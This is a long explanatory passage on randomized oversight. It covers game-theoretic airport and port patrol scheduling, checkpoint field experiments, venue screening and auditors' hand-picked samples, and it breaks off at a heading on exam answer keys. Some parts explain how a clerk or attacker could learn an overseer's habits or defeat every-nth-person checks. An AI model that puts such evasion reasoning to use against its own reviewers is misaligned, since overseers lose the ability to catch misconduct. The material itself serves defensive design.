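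Feedback seems to work better when it shows people what they are doing wrong. In *Can People Behave "Randomly"?*, Neuringer (1986) gave people their results on several statistical tests as they practised producing random sequences. With enough training, they learned to produce sequences that those tests could not distinguish from a computer's random numbers. They could see which measure was off and change their choices until it improved, whereas someone who sees only that she has lost money has to work out why she is predictable.

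These results are therefore compatible. Detailed feedback and long practice can remove the patterns that the feedback covers, whereas a running score may do little. Neuringer's trained participants showed only that they could pass the tests they had practised on, and an opponent might look for other patterns.

Professional tennis players have much more practice at being unpredictable and better reasons for it, since a server who favours one side makes the return easier. Walker and Wooders (2001), in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, found that leading players won about equally often whether they served to the left or the right, as game theory predicts, but that they changed direction too often to be random. Hsu, Huang and Tang (2007) looked at a broader set of matches that included women and juniors, and did not find this excess. Even if it is real, it may be of little use to a returner, who has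 a fraction of a second to react, whereas a clerk can study a reviewer's choices for months before acting on them.

Kim, Ohara and Kurokawa (2026), in *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness*, tested whether people are more random when playing against another person than against a computer that chooses at random. Nine people played rock-paper-scissors against one another in 108 matches of 300 rounds, which gave 216 sequences of choices. The researchers scored each sequence by its *Lempel–Ziv complexity*, which is higher when a sequence contains fewer repeated patterns. No one had scored above 84 against the random computer. Against other people, only six of the 216 sequences did, with a top score of 86.

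This is weak evidence that a human opponent helps. The highest score in any group depends partly on how many sequences the group contains, and all the matches involved the same nine people.

In the same data, the players took little advantage of one another. They chose the move that would beat their opponent's most common recent move between 33.6% and 34.2% of the time, depending on how many recent moves the researchers counted. Chance would give 33.3%. The players may have used other strategies that this measure misses, but a computer can detect habits that a human opponent makes little use of.

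When a player chose the move that would beat the other's recent favourite, the other's moves tended to become slightly more even afterwards. To check whether this depended on the two players reacting to each other, Kim and colleagues shifted one player's moves in time relative to the other's and repeated the analysis. Over the whole data set, the link was about as strong in the shifted sequences as in the real ones. It was stronger in the real ones only when one player had recently been favouring a move heavily. The researchers do not claim to have proved that one player's response caused the other to change, but the result suggests that opponents correct each other's biases mainly when those biases are obvious.

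A reviewer usually gets even less feedback than these players did. People playing matching pennies can at least see when they are losing. If a clerk predicts a reviewer's checks and breaks the rules only when she isn't looking, she finds nothing wrong and may conclude that everyone is following the rules.

### The value of a small advantage

The share of correct guesses can be misleading when an overseer checks only a few items. If she checks 10% of them, someone who always guesses "no check" is right 90% of the time without knowing anything about her habits. A violator cares about the chance of a check when he chooses to act.

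The value of predicting a person's choice is easier to see when there are two equally likely options. Suppose a reviewer has time each working day to check one of two batches of invoices, and a clerk can put a false invoice in either. The clerk loses 1 if she checks the batch with the false invoice and gains 1 if she checks the other. If she chooses by tossing a coin, he gains nothing on average, however long he studies her.

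Now suppose that she chooses the batch herself, and that he behaves honestly for the first 125 days while he records her choices. If he can then predict her as well as the best programs predicted the volunteers, he will escape 64% of the time and be caught the other 36%. His average gain is 0.28 a day, or 70 over the next 250 working days. Luck would typically move this total by about 15 either way, so he is almost certain to make a net gain.

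The reviewer's daily choices might be harder to predict than rapid typing. But the programs had to guess every time, whereas the clerk can stay honest when he is unsure and cheat only after runs that make the reviewer's next choice easy to predict.

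## Airport checkpoints and guard patrols

Police at Los Angeles International Airport do not have enough officers to stop cars on every road into the airport, so they set up checkpoints on only some of them. Until 2007 they chose the roads by a simple routine. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008), which describes the system that replaced this routine, cites the police as saying that a checkpoint active one day was inactive the next. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) adds that the police ran only one checkpoint a day, left it in place all day, and cycled through a fixed list of locations.

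Anyone who had watched a full cycle could tell from the date which road the police would guard. An attacker who knew the airport's list could have predicted the location every time, whereas the habits of people in the laboratory only improve an observer's odds of guessing correctly.

The police wanted random schedules, and researchers at the University of Southern California built a program called ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes) to produce them. It began scheduling checkpoints in August 2007 and patrols with bomb-sniffing dogs that November.

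### How ARMOR makes a schedule

The program starts with a list of each side's options. The police can put checkpoints on any combination of roads, and an attacker can come in by any one road or stay away. In the largest version of the dog patrol problem, the police had 784 possible deployments across the terminals.

ARMOR needs two payoffs, one for the police and one for the attacker, for every combination of their choices. The payoffs depend on how much damage an attack by that road could do and on the chance that a checkpoint there would catch the attacker, which is lower in heavy traffic. The airport's security experts supplied the estimates. One side's gain need not equal the other's loss, because even an attacker who is caught may value the publicity.

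The police also don't know who might attack. They might think there is a 20% chance of facing a well-financed group and an 80% chance of facing an amateur. ARMOR keeps a separate table of payoffs for each type of attacker and weights the tables by these probabilities.

It then treats the problem as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower learns it before choosing their own. Here the police are the leader, because attackers can watch the airport for weeks before they act. Pita and colleagues illustrate the value of commitment with a small game. The leader chooses a row, the follower chooses a column, and each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

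| | Follower plays C | Follower plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays A** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Leader plays B** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both players choose at the same time, the leader should play A, which pays her more than B whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and plays C, so the leader gets 2. If she can commit to B, the follower prefers D, and she gets 3. If she commits to tossing a coin between A and B, the follower expects 0.5 from C and 1 from D, so he still plays D, and she gets 3.5 on average.

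The leader can do slightly better by playing A more often, as long as D remains the follower's better choice. She can play A up to two-thirds of the time, at which point he is indifferent and she gets about 3.67 if he still plays D. ARMOR assumes that an indifferent attacker will do what is best for the police. The results for the dog patrols hardly changed when Taylor and colleagues replaced this seemingly optimistic assumption with one in which he chose at random, or did whatever was worst for the police.

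In general, let xᵢ be the probability that the police choose deployment i. An attacker of type t who takes action j can expect

Σᵢ xᵢ Cᵗᵢⱼ,

where C is his payoff, and he picks the action that makes this largest. The program searches for the probabilities that give the police their highest average payoff once every type of attacker has responded in this way.

The last step is to draw the checkpoint locations at random. In Pita and colleagues' example, the police have two checkpoints for three roads, and roads A and B matter much more than C. ARMOR might give a 70% chance to guarding A and B, 15% to A and C, and 15% to B and C, so that A and B are each guarded 85% of the time and C 30% of the time. The program draws one of the three pairs at these odds for each time slot. If the odds stay the same, the same pair will come up in two consecutive slots slightly more than half the time, which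 could never have happened under the old routine.

The attacker may know the probabilities, but he must not see which roads the draw has picked. The police could therefore let television stations and newspapers cover ARMOR. According to Taylor and colleagues, experts thought this visibility helped deter attacks.

### Weighted and uniform schedules

A *uniform* random schedule gives every option the same chance. This makes it as hard to predict as possible, but it protects unimportant places as often as important ones.

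In a simple example, one dog guards two terminals. An attacker gains 3 at the large terminal or 1 at the small one if the dog is elsewhere, and loses 1 at either if the dog is there. If the dog is equally likely to be at each, he attacks the large terminal and gains 1 on average. If it spends two-thirds of its time at the large terminal, his average gain is only 1/3 at either. No other split lowers his average gain further, and deterring him completely would take at least 75% coverage of the large terminal and 50% of the small one, which is more than one dog can provide.

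Pita and colleagues compared ARMOR's schedules with uniform ones, using two types of attacker because the real number was secret. ARMOR did better with one, two or three checkpoints, except that with two or three the schedules tied when the only possible attacker was of a type that both of them deterred. The difference was larger for the dogs. These were the payoffs to the police on a Friday:

| Schedule | Dog units | Police payoff |
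|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 6 | −1.47 |
| ARMOR | 3 | 1.37 |
| ARMOR | 5 | 3.50 |
| ARMOR | 6 | 4.50 |

Three dogs on ARMOR's schedule therefore scored higher than six on a uniform one. But these scores are payoffs in the model, not counts of attacks prevented. ARMOR chooses its probabilities to maximize that payoff, so with equal resources it could hardly have scored lower than the uniform schedule. The size of its advantage depends on the experts' estimates, and in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, Pita, Jain and colleagues say their guarantee holds only if those estimates are accurate. Some evidence suggests that moderate errors would do little harm. When the researchers quadrupled the police's penalty for every successful attack, the best strategy stayed the same with one or three checkpoints and changed slightly with two.

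The comparison is also little help in judging what the airport gained by abandoning its old list, because both schedules were random. Taylor and colleagues write that ARMOR also beat hand-made schedules, but they give figures only for the comparison with uniformly random ones.

They also describe laboratory experiments in which people played attackers in a game about pirates guarding treasure. ARMOR's schedules did better than uniform ones whether the players could observe the defence perfectly, partly or not at all. This test is fairer because real people chose the attacks, but the researchers still set the payoffs and the players were not terrorists.

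At the airport, stops at ARMOR's checkpoints turned up firearms seven times in January 2009, and one car held 16 handguns and several rifles. Perrault, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *AI for Social Impact*, report that the police saw a significant increase in seizures of guns and drugs after ARMOR arrived, and that they used it for another ten years. But a bigger budget had also allowed the police to run several checkpoints a day instead of one, and they had started moving them during the day. Either change could have increased seizures even without randomization. Deterrence is even harder to measure, because nobody knows how many people would have attacked without ARMOR.

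### Human overrides

The police wanted to be able to change ARMOR's schedules because they might have information that wasn't in the program, such as a tip about a particular road. ARMOR let them force a checkpoint at a given time, forbid one, or require at least one within a set of time slots. If they forced a combination that had little or no chance of being drawn, or forbade a very likely one, the program warned them but did not stop them.

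A single override can remove all the randomness. In the example with three roads, forbidding a checkpoint on C leaves only the pair A and B. This does no harm if the override is rare and based on a secret tip. But if officers forbid C every Monday because the road is inconvenient, an attacker could notice within a few weeks that it is unguarded on Mondays.

Officers might also change a schedule because it doesn't look random to them. Suppose they reject any pair they used in the previous slot. After they guard A and B, the next pair must include C, so each of the two important roads is left open half the time instead of 15% of the time. This would bring alternation bias back into a schedule designed to avoid it. ARMOR would probably warn the officers, because they would be forbidding its most likely pair, but they could ignore the warning.

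Taylor and colleagues reported that by 2010 the police had not modified the recommended schedules, so the danger from formal overrides was still hypothetical at this airport. Officers had objected that the first dog-patrol schedules dictated their movements in too much detail, and the developers replaced them with looser ones. A handler who can choose a route within a terminal may still have predictable habits.

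People can also interfere less visibly, by adjusting the software that makes the schedule. Security Management's *Software Randomizes Airport Patrols* (2008) reports that in one week of the trial, a checkpoint covered one road only 5% of the time and another road 25% of the time. The magazine describes this as a problem that the developers fixed by adjusting the software. The difference may have been a problem if the two roads were equally important. But Pita and colleagues published similar figures as a sign that the schedule was varied. One location had 5% of checkpoints in the first week and 24% in the second, and another went from none to 14%.

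The percentages in their table fit a total of 21 checkpoints a week, so the first location went from one checkpoint to five, and the second from none to three. Changes this large can arise by chance even when the odds stay the same. If managers respond by evening out each week's totals, they create a quota that an attacker can exploit by counting checkpoints.

### The Coast Guard's patrols

The US Coast Guard has used a related system, PROTECT, to schedule boat patrols in the port of Boston since April 2011. According to Route Fifty's *Advanced game theory goes to work for homeland security* (2016), the Coast Guard later used it in New York, Los Angeles and Houston.

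Shieh, An and colleagues (2012), in *PROTECT*, explain how it differs from ARMOR. A patrol is a round trip through several areas of the port, and the crew can make a short or a long visit to each. A longer visit is more likely to catch an attacker. If a visit has probability a of stopping an attack, the Coast Guard's payoff for that target is

aR + (1 − a)P,

where R is its reward for stopping the attack and P is its (usually negative) payoff if the attack succeeds. With a reward of 150, a penalty of −50 and an even chance of stopping the attack, the payoff is 50.

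PROTECT also allows for attackers who make mistakes. It assumes that the probability of an attack on target i is

exp(λGᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λGⱼ),

where Gᵢ is what the attacker can expect to gain there and λ measures how reliably he picks the best target. If two targets offer him 2 and 1, he chooses the better one half the time when λ is 0, 82% of the time when it is 1.5, and 98% of the time when it is 4. The researchers used 1.5, after Coast Guard experts had ruled out both purely random and perfectly rational attackers. They call the choice of this number a complex issue that needs more work.

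Once PROTECT has chosen which areas a patrol will visit and for how long, it randomly picks a starting time and one of the possible orders for the visits. An attacker who knows that a boat will visit an area therefore still doesn't know when.

Shieh and colleagues also published a rare comparison of real patrols before and after PROTECT was introduced. Their graphs show how often boats visited each area on each day of the week. Before PROTECT, visits peaked on the fifth day and dipped on the second, and the more valuable areas did not consistently get more visits. Afterwards, the dip disappeared and the more valuable areas got more visits throughout the week.

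The earlier pattern is good evidence of a habit that an attacker could have used. The later one is weaker evidence of unpredictability, because totals by weekday cannot show whether one patrol could be used to predict the next. Like Wagenaar's recited alphabet, a strict rotation through nine areas, one a day, would produce perfectly even totals over nine weeks. Researchers would need the sequence of patrols to rule this out, but the Coast Guard released only the totals. It also blurred the scale for security reasons and had merged some of the patrol areas between the two periods. Perrault and colleagues write that the data demonstrated less predictable patrolling, but the graphs establish this only for the weekly calendar.

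The Coast Guard also asked a team of mock attackers to assess the port before and after the change. The team judged that deterrence had improved, but the published account gives no scores. Crews reported more illicit activity even though no boats had been added, and businesses in the port remarked that the Coast Guard seemed to be everywhere. But the mock attackers had also given the crews better guidance on how to patrol, so the new schedules were not the only possible cause of these changes.

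Some users doubted that the schedules were random. One complained that boats kept returning to the same area. The researchers found that this area was worth about ten times as much as those the boats rarely visited, so the program was right to favour it. Another user noticed that no patrol had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. in a 60-day test. If one patrol starts each day, at an hour drawn evenly from 24, an average of about two hours will go unused in 60 days, so the gap was what chance would produce. The researchers had to write a briefing on probability for people without a technical background. Without such an explanation, users could easily spoil a sound schedule by trying to correct it.

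Little else is known about how predictable ordinary patrols are. *How concentrated are police on crime*, a study of more than 77 million GPS signals from 130 patrol cars, notes that researchers know much more about patterns of crime than about patterns of police presence. It examines where and when the cars patrolled and how this matched recorded crime, not whether an offender could predict the next visit. The evidence that guards and police patrol predictably therefore consists mostly of their own accounts and a few cases like Boston, which can't establish how predictable a typical patrol is.

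### Tests with real offenders

Terrorist attacks are too rare to show whether a patrol schedule works, but fare dodging and drunk driving are common enough. Perrault and colleagues describe random patrol schedules for finding fare dodgers on the Los Angeles rail system. At first, officers could not follow the schedules because late trains and medical emergencies kept interrupting their patrols. The researchers then designed schedules that could adapt to interruptions and tested them against the usual practice over 21 days in 2013. Officers using the new schedules caught significantly more people. Because the two methods differed in more than randomness, the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from randomizing the patrols and how much from better planning.

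*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger experiment, a campaign against drunk driving run with the police in the Indian state of Rajasthan. The campaign had a pilot in 2010 and a wider programme in 2011 that covered 183 police stations. Each police chief named the three best places to catch drunk drivers. The researchers then randomly assigned some stations to hold every checkpoint at the best place, and others to move their checkpoints among all three on random days. A third group ran no campaign, and surveyors who visited its stations on 925 nights saw only seven checkpoints.

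Rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17% and deaths by 25%, while fixed checkpoints had no significant effect on either. The number of drunk drivers caught per night stayed steady at the rotating checkpoints and fell at the fixed ones. Drivers apparently learned where the fixed checkpoints were and took other roads. This is the strongest evidence in this field that people exploit a predictable schedule, because the study measured accidents and deaths rather than payoffs in a model.

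But drivers could not predict where the rotating checkpoints would be, and these checkpoints also covered three roads instead of one. The experiment could not separate the two effects because it did not test a published timetable for the same three roads. Concentrating on one road can also make sense. Banerjee and colleagues fitted a model of how drivers learn and used it to simulate other campaigns. If drivers had correctly understood the police's strategy from the start, the best campaign would have lasted 20 days, with 90% of checkpoints on the preferred road. Given what drivers actually believed, it would have lasted 100 days, long enough to convince them that the police were checking every road.

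### Random checks without a device

Stadiums and concert halls often try to check people at random without any software. Kantor and Roberts (2025), in *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues*, report what a research centre at Rutgers University learned from interviews and a survey of selected security directors. One director described a system in which a supervisor was meant to switch on a red light to mark a random lane for extra screening. In practice, the supervisor more often went through the lanes in turn.

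Many venues check every seventh or tenth person and call this random. Kantor and Roberts explain how three people could defeat this system. The first goes through security and stands inside, counting how many people pass between checks. The other two, one of whom has a weapon, swap places in the queue if the armed one would be checked next. Staff weaken the rule further when they skip someone who looks harmless and check the next person instead. One director said the venue's limited experience with random checks had led to unintentional profiling.

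Asking staff to be spontaneous does not solve the problem. Several respondents said that people doing routine work fall into habits, such as always turning left first, even when they try to vary it. A device such as a floor mat that shows a random number to each visitor who steps on it would be more reliable, but none of the experts had used one.

Some directors also avoided random methods because they feared they could not defend them if an attacker got through, and others because they worried that staff would work less well without a fixed routine. More than half of the experts rated random extra checks at the bag table as important, and most thought them feasible, but only 17% had ever tried them. Any venue that cannot check everyone thoroughly risks letting an attacker through, however it chooses whom to check. But a director who used judgement can give a reason for each decision instead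 of having to defend a whole policy of random selection.

Kantor and Roberts calculate how random screening might help a venue that is short of time. Suppose a thorough method finds 95% of weapons and takes 10 seconds per person, while a quick one finds 75% and takes 6 seconds. A venue that can spare only 8 seconds per person would normally use the quick method for everyone. If it instead tosses a coin to choose the method for each visitor, it averages 8 seconds per person and finds 85% of weapons, so the share it misses falls from 25% to 15%. The choice has to be random because an attacker who could pick the method would pick the quick one, which still finds only 75% of weapons.

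Chance also leaves gaps. Kantor and Roberts cite a federal agency's recommendation that employers repeat background checks on a random tenth of their staff every year, including people they have checked recently. The agency assumed that this would cover everyone in ten years. In fact, each person has a 90% chance of being passed over each year. Of 1,000 employees, 900 remain unchecked after one year and 810 after two. After ten years the number is

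1,000 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 349,

or about 35%, because the draws will have picked many of the others more than once.

This matters a great deal if the employer has promised to check everyone, but it does little to weaken the deterrence of misconduct, because everyone faces the same 10% chance each year whatever has happened before. She could divide the staff randomly into ten groups and check one group a year, but people in the first group would know they were safe for the next nine years. A compromise is to use half of the checks on the people who have waited longest and choose people at random from the whole staff for the other half. Everyone would be checked within twenty years, and nobody's chance in any year would fall below 5%.

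## Auditors who pick invoices by hand

Financial auditors also test only a small part of what they are responsible for, and their professional standards have long allowed them to choose it by hand. An auditor with a thousand invoices to examine might pull sixty from here and there in the files and compare each with the delivery note and the payment. In this method, called *haphazard sampling*, she follows no fixed procedure but tries not to favour any kind of invoice, hoping to get something like a random sample.

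In Hall's (2002) survey, *Sampling practices of auditors in public accounting, industry, and government*, auditors in each of the three fields reported that most of their sampling was nonstatistical, meaning that they chose items without a chance process, judged the results without probability theory, or both. They usually chose haphazard sampling.

Large audit firms still allowed haphazard selection more than a decade later. For *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015) questioned the sampling experts at six international firms, including the four biggest. Five of the six firms allowed it in tests of a company's controls, such as a rule that a manager must approve each payment. All six allowed it in at least some tests of the amounts in the accounts. The survey covered the firms' policies, so it does not show how often their auditors picked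 by hand.

### Other ways of choosing

Auditors have several alternatives, which differ mainly in whether anyone can say how likely each invoice was to be chosen.

| Method | What the auditor does | Are the chances known? |
|---|---|---|
| *Random selection* | Draws invoice numbers from a random number generator | Yes |
| *Systematic selection* | Takes every 50th invoice after a starting point | Yes, if she draws the starting point at random |
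| *Monetary unit sampling* | Draws individual dollars at random and tests the invoices that contain them | Yes, and they rise with the size of the invoice |
| *Haphazard sampling* | Picks by hand and tries to favour nothing | No |
| *Block selection* | Takes a run of neighbouring invoices, such as one week's | Usually not |
| *Judgement-based selection* | Picks the invoices she thinks are most important or suspicious | No, because she isn't leaving the choice to chance |

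An auditor who selects invoices by judgement is deliberately looking for the worst cases, so she should not generalize from them to the invoices she left out. She does generalize from a haphazard sample, so a preference she is unaware of can mislead her.

Most audits combine methods. All six firms in Christensen and colleagues' survey required or encouraged auditors to test every item larger than the *tolerable misstatement*, the biggest total error they can accept in that part of the accounts. Auditors then sample only the smaller items.

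### Experiments on hand-picked samples

The statisticians Deming and Arkin warned in the 1950s that haphazard samples might be unintentionally biased. Hall, Hunton and Pierce (2000) first documented the problem experimentally in *The Use of and Selection Biases Associated with Nonstatistical Sampling in Auditing*, which found that such samples over-represented some items.

By then, some experts were advising auditors to compensate by making haphazard samples up to twice as large. Hall, Herron and colleagues (2001) tested this advice with 142 participants in *The effectiveness of increasing sample size to mitigate the influence of population characteristics*. The participants were final-year accounting students, according to the researchers' summary in the Journal of Accountancy, *Haphazard Sampling and Selection Bias* (2001). They picked samples from two simulated populations, one of items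 in inventory bins and the other of vouchers, the papers that support a payment.

The students were supposed to ignore physical features, but the size and location of the items influenced what they picked. Larger samples reduced this bias slightly in one population and made no statistically significant difference in the other. Hall and colleagues concluded that people may be unable to ignore what items look like when choosing them.

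Working auditors might do better than students, but experience would not necessarily teach them to, because an auditor who favours the bins at eye level gets no signal that she is doing so. The researchers have since attributed the bias to unconscious habits in how people look at things and avoid physical effort, and these habits are not limited to students.

Bins and paper vouchers are physical objects, whereas auditors often choose from a list. The 2001 study left open whether lists have the same problem. Hall, Higson and colleagues (2012), in *Haphazard sampling*, took up this question with *control listings*, the lists of records from which auditors make their selections. As their summary, also called *Haphazard Sampling* (2013), explains, they expected three influences on the choice:

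- auditors try to save effort when they select items;
- they try to make the sample varied;
- some entries on a list look different from others.

Three experiments confirmed several differences between haphazard and random samples. The researchers concluded that haphazard sampling may not be a reliable substitute for random sampling even when auditors work from a list, which is when random numbers are easiest to use.

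The wish for variety makes selections depend on one another. After picking an invoice from one page, an auditor may feel that the next should come from somewhere else, much as people avoid repeats in laboratory experiments. This habit can show in the sample. If a computer randomly draws 60 invoices from a numbered list of 1,000, the sample will contain three or four pairs of consecutive invoices on average, and at least one pair about 98% of the time. An auditor who spreads her choices evenly may pick no consecutive invoices.

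Spreading choices out can improve accuracy. Invoices close together on a list often resemble each other, so a spread-out sample avoids testing near-duplicates. Auditors rarely use block selection for the same reason. Their preferences for invoices of a certain size, position or appearance are a more serious problem because they can leave whole classes of items under-represented.

### Why a larger sample does not cure the bias

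An auditor's preference for certain invoices distorts her estimate of the error rate only if those invoices are more or less likely than others to contain errors. If she picks twice as many invoices from blue folders as from green ones, and mistakes are equally common in both, her estimate will still be right on average. But untidy, unusual or hard-to-find records may well contain more mistakes, and she cannot know whether they do until she tests them.

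Suppose 10% of a company's 100,000 invoices contain an error, and that each of these is half as likely to be picked as a correct invoice. In general, if a share *e* of the invoices have errors and each is *w* times as likely to be picked as a correct one, errors will make up on average a share

we / (we + 1 − e)

of the sample. Here this is 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. The size of the sample does not appear in the formula.

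| Invoices tested | Errors found, on average | Range of most estimates | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.8% to 9.7% | 10% |
| 400 | 21 | 3.0% to 7.5% | 10% |
| 1,600 | 84 | 4.1% to 6.4% | 10% |

A larger sample reduces the effect of luck but not the bias in how the auditor picks invoices, so the estimates cluster more tightly around the wrong number. An auditor who tests 1,600 invoices has more reason to feel confident than one who tests 100, but her estimate is almost certain to be wrong. The bias would shrink only if she tested so many invoices that she ran out of the ones she preferred.

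The same bias can change an auditor's verdict on an account. Suppose the invoices in this example contain $60,000 of overstatements and the tolerable misstatement is $50,000. If the errors are of similar size, a random sample will give an average estimate of $60,000, and the auditor will object. The hand-picked sample will give an average estimate of about $32,000, which looks acceptable.

More testing does help when the auditor needs to find only one failure. In an example from the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard for audits of US public companies, an auditor can tolerate a control that fails up to 5% of the time. If she tests 60 items and finds no failures, she may conclude the control is good enough. With random selection, a control that really fails 5% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing this test. If she is half as likely to pick each failure as each other item, the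 control's chance of passing rises to 21%.

Testing 90 items would reduce the control's chance of passing to about 10%, and testing 120 would reduce it to 4%. But the auditor doesn't know how strong her bias is. If she were only a quarter as likely to pick the failures, the control would still pass a test of 120 items 21% of the time, and if she never picked them, it would always pass.

Some firms nevertheless use larger samples to compensate. In Christensen and colleagues' survey, three of the six firms added items to haphazard samples when testing amounts. Of the five firms that allowed haphazard selection in tests of controls, only one mentioned adding items. The audit sampling guide from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) suggests adding 10% to 50%, which would not fully make up for the bias in this example.

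### Current standards

Auditors in many countries follow the International Standards on Auditing, including ISA 530 on sampling. *Auditing Standard ASA 530 Audit Sampling* (AUASB, 2021), which adopts the text of ISA 530 for Australia, lists haphazard selection among the main methods, alongside random and systematic selection. Auditors who select haphazardly must avoid "any conscious bias or predictability", such as skipping items that are difficult to locate or always choosing the first entry on a page. They may not use haphazard selection for statistical sampling.

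The prohibition on conscious bias does not address the bias that Hall and colleagues found in participants who were trying to ignore size and location. An auditor can sincerely follow the instruction and still strongly prefer some invoices, because she cannot deliberately avoid a bias she doesn't notice.

The standard requires every item to have "a chance of selection", but with haphazard selection this chance need not be equal or known. ACCA's *Audit sampling*, a teaching article from an international accountancy body, sets the stricter aim of giving every item an equal chance. An invoice that an auditor would pick once in ten thousand audits meets the standard's requirement but not ACCA's aim.

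US rules are similar. The PCAOB's standard AS 2315 accepts both haphazard and random-based selection as ways to get a representative sample when testing amounts. For tests of controls, it gives only random-based selection as an example, but calls it "one means" of getting such a sample, so it does not rule out picking by hand. Christensen and colleagues note that the AICPA's standard, which applies to US audits outside the PCAOB's rules, also permits haphazard selection.

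Neither set of rules seems likely to change soon. The international wording on haphazard selection also appears in a 2010 version of the standard in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*. The international board is revising its standards on audit evidence, but the IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026) lists no revision of ISA 530, and the main changes described in the AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) do not concern haphazard selection. In the US, an amendment to AS 2315 takes effect on 15 December 2026, but it affects only a paragraph about mistakes unrelated to sampling.

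### The case for picking by hand

The main argument for nonstatistical methods is cost. The PCAOB points out that firms using statistical sampling must pay to train auditors, design each sample to meet statistical requirements and select the items. It lets auditors weigh these costs against the benefits.

Most of these arguments are against statistical *evaluation*, but an auditor can select randomly without it. She can list the invoices in a spreadsheet, put a random number beside each, sort by that number and test the first sixty. She can then evaluate the results however she likes. Christensen and colleagues note that programs such as Excel make random selection straightforward. It also takes less work than testing the thirty extra invoices that a 50% penalty would require.

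A better argument for picking by hand is that a small random sample can be unrepresentative by chance. Christensen and colleagues report that firms' samples for testing amounts ranged from one item to 200. An auditor picking ten invoices by hand can easily include every quarter of the year, but if she picks them at random from a year with equal numbers in each quarter, there is about a 22% chance that she will miss at least one quarter.

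But she can also do this by dividing the invoices into quarters and drawing a few at random from each. Auditors call this *stratification*, and both sets of standards encourage it where it makes a sample more efficient. It guarantees the variety that people try to achieve by hand and leaves the choice within each quarter to chance.

Random selection is also difficult when records are not on a usable list, such as papers in drawers or parts in a warehouse. Numbering them all could take longer than testing the sample. But Hall and colleagues found bias in just this kind of physical selection, so the extra work is a poor reason to trust auditors to choose by eye.

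An auditor can often draw a random sample without numbering every voucher. Suppose the vouchers are in ten drawers, with between 50 and 200 in each. She can draw a random drawer number from 1 to 10 and a random position from 1 to 200, and draw both again whenever the drawer has no voucher at that position. Every voucher then has the same chance of being picked, and she has to count only far enough to find each position or see that it doesn't exist. If she chose a drawer at random and then a voucher at random from those in it, a voucher in a drawer of 50 would be four times as likely to be picked as one in a drawer of 200.

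Defenders can also reply that a sample is rarely the auditor's only evidence. She may compare this year's totals with last year's, write to customers to confirm what they owe, and test all large items separately. One firm in the survey accepted a 30% confidence level from sampling when risks were low and its other tests were effective. In such cases a biased sample may do little harm. But when an auditor relies mainly on the sample, the saving from picking by hand is small compared with the harm from a wrong conclusion.

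### Bad estimates and deliberate exploitation

Hall and colleagues' experiments had no dishonest clerk, so they show that auditors may misjudge a set of records, but not that companies exploit this. There seems to be no documented case of a company exploiting auditors' unconscious preferences for certain sizes, positions or layouts. The lack of cases is weak evidence that it never happens, because a successful attempt would look like a clean audit.

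An auditor's preferences can produce bad estimates or give someone an opportunity to cheat, and either can happen without the other. Suppose half of a company's 1,000 invoices are on a clear form and half on a cramped one, and an auditor picks 40 of the clear ones and 10 of the cramped ones to test. If honest mistakes are equally common on both forms, her estimate of how common they are will be right on average. But a clerk who knows her habits can put ten false invoices on the cramped form, where each has a 2% chance of being tested instead of 5%. The chance that she tests none of the ten is about 82%, compared with 60% if she had chosen 50 invoices at random.

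Auditors usually have to ask the company for the documents they want to see, so after a few years the clerk would have a list of everything they had requested and could learn such habits from it. He would gain less from the auditor's tendency to spread her choices, because she usually makes them after he has recorded the invoices. He cannot wait for one check and then act before the next, as someone watching a patrol can.

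When an auditor tests controls partway through the year, she may have taken her whole sample by September. A clerk who knows she won't test any more can then cheat from October onwards without her tests catching him. The PCAOB therefore recommends a sampling method that can select items from the entire period under audit.

Clerks can also split a large false invoice into small ones to get round the rule that auditors test every large item. Monetary unit sampling removes much of the advantage of doing this. Suppose an auditor draws 50 dollars at random from a $1 million account that includes a false $10,000 invoice. The chance that at least one of those dollars belongs to the false invoice is about 39%. If the clerk splits it into ten invoices of $1,000, the chance of hitting at least one of them is the same, because the number of false dollars hasn't changed.

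No method of selection helps if the company controls what the auditor can choose from. She cannot find a missing invoice by sampling a list that omits it, so the international standard requires her to seek evidence that the list is complete. A company might also claim to have lost a document she has chosen. If she then picked another, the company could block any selection it disliked, even one made by a computer. The standard requires her to count the item as an error unless she can test it in some other suitable way.

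## Examinations: answer keys, seating and invigilators

Exam staff also make choices that work best when candidates cannot predict them. The writer of a multiple-choice question puts the correct answer in one of four or five positions. An invigilator, who supervises the exam room, decides where to walk and whom to watch. Researchers know most about the placing of answers, because every published test comes with an *answer key* that records the position of each one.

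### Correct answers in the middle

Question writers tend to put the correct answer in the middle. *Guess Where* (Attali and Bar-Hillel, 2001) found that, in single questions, writers preferred middle positions to end positions by as much as three or four to one. People guessing the answer favored the middle in about the same proportion. Bar-Hillel's later explanation, summarized in the Association for Psychological Science's *Examining the Mechanics of Different Types of Choice*, is that people competing to hide or find something avoid positions that stand out.

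If correct answers were placed in the middle three times as often as at the ends, each middle position in a four-option question would hold the correct answer 37.5% of the time, and each end position 12.5%. A candidate who knew this and always guessed B would be right 37.5% of the time instead of 25%. A candidate who didn't know this but guessed with the same preference as the writer would be right about 31% of the time. This may be why Attali and Bar-Hillel found that questions with the answer in the middle were easier and did less to separate strong candidates from weak ones.

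Guessers favour the middle option even when this brings no benefit. *The effect of domain and framing on elicited risk aversion* reports an experiment in which the correct answer was placed at random. People with no knowledge of the subject chose the middle of five options 33% of the time. Some AI models also favour particular positions.

Writers can avoid the habit. *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty* found no such bias in a set of veterinary exams, where most of the staff knew about the problem and put the options in alphabetical or numerical order. Sorting stops the writer from choosing the right answer's position, but it doesn't make that position random. If the writer invents wrong numbers on both sides of the right one, numerical order will put the right one in the middle.

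### Balanced keys

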